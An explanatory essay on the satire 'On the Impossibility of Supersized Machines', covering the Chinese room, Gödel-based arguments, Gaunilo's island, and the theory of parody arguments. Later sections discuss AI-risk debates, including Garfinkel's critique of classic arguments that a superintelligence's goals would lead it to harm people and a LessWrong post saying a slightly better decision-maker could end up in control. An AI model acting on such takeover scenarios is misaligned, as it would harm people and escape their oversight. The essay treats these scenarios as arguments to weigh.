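In its next mock proof, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" concedes for the sake of argument that a machine could be physically larger than a person. But it claims there is a more meaningful kind of largeness, the kind people mean when they call someone "larger than life". This largeness is not physical, so science may never explain it, and the idea of a machine "living large" seems absurd. The paper concludes that machines will never *truly* be large. It calls the problem of explaining this kind of largeness the "hard problem" of largeness, after the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the problem of why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all.

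The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this type, the Chinese room, in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as sensible answers, although he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

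Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, but whether superintelligence is possible doesn't depend on who is right. The thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so it can't show that a program could never produce such answers.

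In an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book in the *New York Review of Books*, Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014). He argued that a computer could not set out to destroy us from malice, because real malice requires consciousness, which computers lack. He also denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess against Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing.

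Kasparov still lost the match. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. That person will care how good Deep Blue's moves are, not whether it counts as a chess player. Computers can also do harm without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Searle himself found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human in sight, and those robots wouldn't need to be conscious.

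The mock proof changes the meaning of "large" halfway through. Searle's review does the same with "intelligence" if he meant it as an answer to Bostrom, because Bostrom's definition concerns performance. Bostrom calls his definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and MIRI points out that Searle never mentions this.

Searle could therefore be right that no program understands anything, and a program could still outperform us at nearly everything. Consciousness matters more for other questions, such as whether people could wrong a machine by mistreating it. It might also matter for ability. MIRI concedes that nobody knows what consciousness does for human beings, so we can't rule out that a machine would need it to plan as well as we do. A sceptic who could show that a machine would need consciousness for this, and that no machine can be conscious, would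 have a real impossibility argument. But the Chinese room doesn't support the first claim, since the man in it answers perfectly well without understanding anything.

### Quantum mechanics and Gödel

The last mock proof begins with a real puzzle in quantum mechanics. In the traditional account, a particle may have no definite position until someone measures it, and physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. Garfinkel and colleagues attribute the power to measure to human largeness. They then bring in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and two equations from quantum stochastic calculus, which physicists use to describe random noise in quantum systems. The equations, which have nothing to do with the size of a machine, define an integral and give the amount it changes with the order of multiplication.

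After a remark about sets "large enough to contain themselves", "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" omits the remaining details as too dense for a general audience and concludes that supersized machines cannot be made. The support offered is an illustration captioned "Machines cannot be large", whose source is a Facebook message. The joke is about borrowed authority, since a reader who can't follow the calculus may assume that the missing steps exist and that an expert could supply them. One defence is to find where the conclusion first appears and check what leads to it. Here the conclusion first appears in the last line, with no reasoning that leads to it.

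The satire also states Gödel's theorem loosely, as a result about any "sufficiently expressive" system. The theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer program could list. For any such system, there is a statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. The theorem would fail without the condition about listing the axioms. A system that took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic, but no program could list its axioms.

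Gödel numbered the formulas and proofs of F, which let him express facts about proofs as facts about whole numbers. He then built a statement, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F did prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In outline it goes like this:

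1. Suppose a program could do exactly the mathematics that a certain mathematician can do. What it can prove is then what some formal system F can prove.
2. Her reasoning is sound, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own statement G.
4. The mathematician has followed Gödel's reasoning, so she can see that G is true.
5. She therefore knows a mathematical truth that the program cannot prove, and the program was not her equal after all.

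The standard objection is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F captures all of her mathematics, so she would have to establish that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if she is equivalent to F, she can't prove it either. She may feel sure that her reasoning is consistent, but the logician Gottlob Frege felt sure of his system until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in a 1902 letter.

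Another machine can also do what the mathematician was supposed to do. If its programmers add "F is consistent" to the axioms of the formal system F, it can easily prove G, the Gödel sentence of F. It then has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove.

Penrose later proposed that the brain relies on physics that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for it in quantum effects inside nerve cells. This is presumably why the satire combines quantum mechanics and Gödel in one proof. Even if Penrose were right, a machine that could never prove its own Gödel sentence might still outdo us in virtually all domains of interest, including most of mathematics.

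AI systems have since settled questions that human mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In November 2026 a proof found with the help of AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, and the problem asks whether something similar always happens in a space of infinitely many dimensions. Formally, it asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's counterexample is an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas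 y sus fronteras, 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results do not refute Lucas and Penrose, who argued that every program has some truth it cannot prove, namely its own G. Neither result is the G of the system that found it. Lucas could have agreed in 1961 that a program which tried every possible proof, shortest first, would eventually reach any theorem that has a formal proof. The results do count against the idea, often drawn from the argument, that mathematics at the highest level needs a kind of insight no computer can match. To find its counterexample, Claude, a computer program, did something human mathematicians had not managed in decades of trying. It may have done so without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Gödel showed that the formal systems behind the proof checkers must be incomplete if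 they are consistent, but their incompleteness did not prevent these results.

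## What the parody refutes and how readers have used it

### Gaunilo's island

The most famous parallel argument in philosophy dates from about 1078 and concerns an island. Anselm, a monk who later became Archbishop of Canterbury, had offered a proof that God exists. It runs roughly like this:

1. By "God" we mean a being than which nothing greater can be thought.
2. Even a person who denies that God exists understands those words, so the being exists at least in that person's mind.
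3. It is greater to exist in reality than to exist only in the mind.
4. If the being existed only in the mind, we could think of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality. But nothing greater can be thought.
5. God therefore exists in reality.

Gaunilo, another monk, replied on behalf of the fool in the Psalms who says there is no God. He asked readers to think of a lost island better than every other country. We understand the words, so the island exists in our minds, and it would be greater if it existed in reality too. By Anselm's reasoning, the greatest island we can conceive of must therefore exist. Speaks (2005) summarizes the objection in *Gaunilo’s reply to Anselm*: if Anselm's proof were sound, we could give a sound proof of the island, and we can't. Philosophers say that an argument like Anselm's "proves too much" because its reasoning would also establish something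 known to be false.

Gaunilo presumably believed in God himself, but he objected to the proof. In the terms that Walton (2009) discusses in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, his island is an "undercutting" objection, which attacks the support for a conclusion, rather than a "rebutting" one, which gives a reason to think the conclusion false. If a vase looks red, learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts your belief that it is red, while seeing it look white in daylight rebuts that belief.

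Anselm's defenders looked for a difference between God and islands that would save the proof. Danielyan, in *On behalf of St Anselm*, recounts Alvin Plantinga's argument that the qualities that make an island great have no maximum. However many palm trees an island has, it could have one more, so "the greatest island that can be thought" makes no more sense than "the largest whole number". Knowledge does seem to have a maximum, because a being that knew everything could not know more. Brian Garrett replied in 2013 that an island's qualities also have maxima, if we understand them properly. For example, a perfect island might have the ideal number of palm trees, and adding another would spoil the view. Philosophers still disagree about this, although Grim (1982), in *In Behalf of 'In Behalf of the Fool'*, remarked that the island "has not done so well" over the centuries as Anselm's God.

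Even if Plantinga is right, Gaunilo's parody forces defenders of the proof above to argue that greatness has a maximum, which the proof leaves open. Likewise, a sceptic who answers the satire by pointing to a difference between size and intelligence has to defend that difference.

### How much one bad parallel can show

According to Juthe, the strength of a parallel argument depends on how clearly it matches the original, how clearly its premises are true and how clearly its conclusion is false. All seven mock proofs have an obviously false conclusion, since everyone has seen machines larger than people, such as buses. The proofs vary more on the other two criteria. The premise that size has many measures is plainly true and closely matches Kelly's premise about intelligence. But hardly anyone believes that "living large" refers to a real property that science can't explain, whereas consciousness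 does puzzle scientists. The parody of arguments like Searle's is therefore weaker than the parody of arguments like Kelly's.

Two arguments can match without having the same logical form. Juthe's example comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who was attacking an argument for a god-like moral government of the universe. Its premises are that I always have most reason to do what will make me happiest in the long run, and that I always have most reason to do what morality requires. Without a moral government the two would sometimes conflict, so there must be one. Mackie imagined a general who reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army must withdraw or be wiped out. It must not be wiped out, and it must not withdraw, because that would let down its allies, so the general concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

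The original argument looks valid and the general's clearly isn't, but both infer a fact from what it would be convenient to do.

How much a parody damages an argument also depends on whether the argument is deductive or based on evidence. A deductive argument is meant to guarantee its conclusion if its premises are true, so a single case with true premises and a false conclusion refutes it, whatever the case is about. An argument from evidence is meant to show only that its conclusion is likely. If Jane has red spots and a fever, she probably has measles. A boy with the same symptoms who has chickenpox doesn't refute this, because "probably" allows for exceptions.

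A parallel argument can still weaken an argument from evidence. Another of Juthe's examples is James Fieser's reply to a common argument for God. The argument is that life-sustaining conditions on Earth are probable if God exists and improbable otherwise, and that we should accept whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. Fieser replied that pyramid-building technology is probable if aliens supplied it and improbable otherwise, so by the same rule we should believe that aliens supplied it.

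Suppose that aliens, if they had come, would certainly have brought the technology, and that ancient people had a 1 in 100 chance of inventing it on their own. If we had given aliens a one-in-a-million chance of having come, the pyramids would raise that to only about one in 10,000. The rule is bad because it ignores how likely each hypothesis was to start with. But someone who began by giving God an even chance, and otherwise used the same figures, would end up 99% sure. Fieser's parody refutes the rule, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence for God is, because that depends on facts about God, not aliens.

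*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* concludes that machines larger than humans are "in fact impossible". A single exception is enough to defeat an argument for a conclusion that strong. A sceptic might claim only that superintelligence is probably a long way off, because scientists have long tried and failed to explain the mind. Pointing out that biologists have also failed to explain growth does not refute this weaker claim. The strength of repeated failure as evidence depends on the field, since it is good evidence about perpetual motion machines but was poor evidence about aeroplanes in 1902.

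### Four objections to the satire

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of the paper, but a critic could make at least four reasonable objections to it.

One objection to the parody is that size is too simple to stand in for intelligence. Size is easy to measure and sizes add up, while intelligence may be neither measurable nor additive. Juthe discusses a similar case, in which someone argues that there are no moral principles because people disagree about what they are, and someone else replies that people also disagree about the exact heights of mountains. The natural response is that people can measure mountains but not moral principles.

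This kind of difference matters only if the argument relies on it. The difficulty of measuring intelligence neither strengthens nor weakens the claim that people believe in superintelligence because of inherited fears. The difference matters more for Kelly's argument, but even there, people can compare things before they can measure them. Slate Star Codex's *Links 5/17* (2017) repeats a remark that, before there were thermometers, people mocked the idea of measuring temperature. Those people still knew that a fire was hotter than snow. The sceptic is the one who needs intelligence to be additive, to argue that a person and a machine together will always beat the machine.

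A critic could make a stronger argument by borrowing Plantinga's idea of a maximum. Some skills have a ceiling, even though size may have no practical one. A bright child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw with that child. If people were already close to perfect in most domains of interest, superintelligence would be impossible. But people turned out to be far from perfect at chess and Go, so a critic would need evidence that most other domains are more like noughts and crosses.

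Another objection is that the satirists picked weak arguments or made them sound worse than they were. They named no sceptics, so nobody could complain of being misquoted and readers couldn't check the parodies against the originals. Kelly's essay is the best answer to this objection. It appeared after the satire, so the satirists can't have distorted it, and Slate Star Codex judged that it "in some cases uses exactly the arguments" they had parodied. But the objection does hold for sceptics with better arguments. Landgrebe and Smith's case from mathematics is much more careful than anything in the paper, and the satire alone doesn't answer it.

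A critic might also say that the comparison is unfair, because readers in 2017 laughed at the mock proofs having seen large machines such as cranes, but did not know that superintelligence was possible. This is true, but a parallel argument needs a conclusion that everyone already knows to be false. The seven proofs would be just as bad for someone living 20,000 years ago who had never seen a machine, though that person would find the flaws harder to see. The existence of cranes doesn't make superintelligence more likely. A reader who concludes that superintelligence is as certain as cranes has been misled, though the paper doesn't claim this.

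The last objection is that ridicule pleases people who already agree and annoys everyone else. Juthe cites some evidence for this from research by Bryan Whaley, who compared passages making the same point with and without an analogy. In one pair, the writer argues that some whales are plentiful enough to hunt. One version ends by comparing a total ban to giving up pork because a single breed of pig is dying out, and the other says that the ban ignores the whales that aren't threatened. Audiences found the writer who used the analogy less ethical and competent.

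Juthe thinks this applies mainly when the analogy is also an attack on the opponent, and advises against parodies so ridiculous that they make the opponent look stupid. He adds that people trust an analogy less when its two subjects are very different, even if the reasoning is just as good. The satire goes against both points. In its defence, it humiliates no one by name, and it may work better on onlookers than on the sceptics.

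For an actual argument with a sceptic, Juthe suggests looking instead for a general principle behind the argument and offering a counterexample. His example is a Swedish newspaper that asked why we lock the lavatory door if people with nothing to hide shouldn't mind surveillance. If the newspaper offers this as an analogy, a supporter of surveillance can say that lavatories are different. If it is a counterexample to "people with nothing to hide should not mind being watched", the supporter has to come up with a better principle. One could likewise ask a sceptic whether engineers can ever outdo something in nature that they don't understand. The *Great Eastern* shows that they can, so the sceptic has to explain what is special about intelligence.

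### Turning the method round

Arguments for worrying about superintelligence can be parodied too. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chollet's 2017 essay called such an explosion impossible, and Yudkowsky defended the idea in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

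The following parody of the simplest version is the present author's own:

1. Large cranes help people to build larger cranes, because they can lift heavier parts higher.
2. There is already a crane larger than any human.
3. It can help to build a larger crane, which can help to build a larger one still, and so on.
4. Cranes will therefore soon be taller than Mount Everest.

Builders do use cranes to put up larger cranes, but no crane is anywhere near as tall as Everest. Even if each crane is larger than the last, it doesn't follow that they can grow without limit. Suppose the first is 100 metres tall. If each new crane is 50% taller than the one before, the twelfth new one will be almost 13 kilometres tall. But if the first new crane adds 50 metres, the next 25, the next 12.5 and so on, they will never reach 200 metres. Weight also limits real cranes. Doubling every dimension makes a crane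 eight times as heavy, but the cross-section of its steel grows only fourfold, so each square centimetre has to bear twice the load.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that a crane only lifts the parts of its successor, whereas an intelligent machine would design its successor and might find a way around whatever was holding it back. That may be right, but it is a claim about how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next one, and the simple version of the argument doesn't support that claim.

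Garfinkel, the satire's first-named author, has used the method against arguments for AI risk himself. He did so in a long interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. One classic argument says that most of the goals a superintelligent machine could have would lead it to do harm, so the one we build will probably do harm. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, each either open or closed, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and only one of them has every window closed. It would still be silly to predict that planes will fly with their windows open, because engineers don't choose designs at random. What matters is whether the process that produces the machine favours harmless designs.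 (A defender could answer that engineers can see an open window, and that a machine's goals are much harder to inspect.)

He also objected that the classic stories involve a massive jump in the abilities of a single system. He thought it at least as plausible that AI would improve gradually. By the time one system could do everything a person can, others might already outdo people at most tasks. Serious safety problems would then probably show up first as smaller failures in weaker systems, and people would have some chance to prepare. He admitted that a warning isn't always enough, citing climate change.

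Søren Elverlin replied that September with 80 minutes of video. His main complaint, summarised in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, is that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in Bostrom's book or in the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Garfinkel was thus open to the same charge of caricature as the satire. Lempel, who had conducted the interview, pointed Elverlin to four documents where Garfinkel had written out his views. Elverlin said he had dismissed them early on, which might have been a mistake, and promised to read them carefully.

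Garfinkel still thought working on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future and wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing. He had made fun of the idea that superintelligence is impossible, and he did not contradict himself three years later by doubting some of the best-known reasons for thinking it would be a catastrophe.

### Reposts and a sequel

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, was one of the earliest to react. In May 2017 he linked to the satire and Kelly's essay one after the other. He thought the essay was poor, but he was pleased that Kelly treated belief in superintelligence as a scientific orthodoxy to be challenged, when earlier critics had treated it as a crackpot idea.

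Aaron Gertler reposted *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 April 2020 and called it "the best April Fool's Day joke in the history of effective altruism". Many readers there already took AI risk seriously, so his praise is little evidence that the joke persuades sceptics.

The most ambitious tribute is Gwern Branwen's *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* (2024), a 23,000-word essay arguing that no machine will ever solve a Rubik's Cube faster than a human. Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, had Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write it in June 2024, with the 2017 paper as its guide. He had wanted an AI to write a sequel since 2017, but GPT-3, the best model available in 2020, could not sustain an essay for even 1,000 words.

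Without guidance, the models of the time tended to start writing without a plan and to stay vague, so Branwen broke the work into steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o drew up a starting list of bad arguments in 16 categories, from the philosophy of mind to economics, religion and postmodernism, with a supposed proponent for each. Working from that list, Claude wrote a title, an abstract and a table of contents, then the sections one by one. Branwen told it to revise each draft, though he couldn't tell how much it really did. When he asked for improvements, Claude suggested a glossary, ethical guidelines and a mock peer review with praise from imaginary experts, and he had it write those too. He judged the result "mostly successful", since it was coherent for its length and made fun of many arguments fairly well. He thought he could have written a better essay, but it would have taken him much longer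 and probably covered far fewer topics.

The essay's conclusion was already false when Claude wrote it. The records at the time were 0.305 seconds for a machine and 3.13 seconds for a person, according to IET's *Mitsubishi robot sets Guinness World Record for solving Rubik's Cube*. Xuanyi Geng set a new human record of 2.51 seconds on 6 October 2026 (Guinness World Records, *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*), and a Mitsubishi Electric robot set a new machine record of 0.081 seconds on 26 November (Guinness World Records, *Fastest robot to solve a puzzle cube*). The machine was about ten times as fast as the person in 2024 and is now about 31 times as fast.

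Solving a cube is more like thinking than being large is, so by Juthe's account readers should accept this comparison more easily. But a sceptic can say that solving a cube is a narrow task, and that much of the robot's lead comes from fast motors.

Readers have also cited the satire seriously. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a machine would only have to make slightly but consistently better decisions than people to end up in control. Its author thinks the arguments on both sides of the debate are bad, and refers readers to "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" instead of rebutting the sceptics in the post. When a commenter was confused because the paper is an April Fools' prank, the author agreed that it was, but called it "pretty accurate" about the arguments they had seen that AI can't exist or wouldn't be dangerous if it did.

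That claims too much for the paper, which parodies only impossibility arguments. For something more serious, the author recommended Cegłowski's 2016 talk, but complained that it mostly compares worries about AI to other things and points out that those things aren't worrying. The satire also argues by comparison, since it consists of seven parallel arguments.
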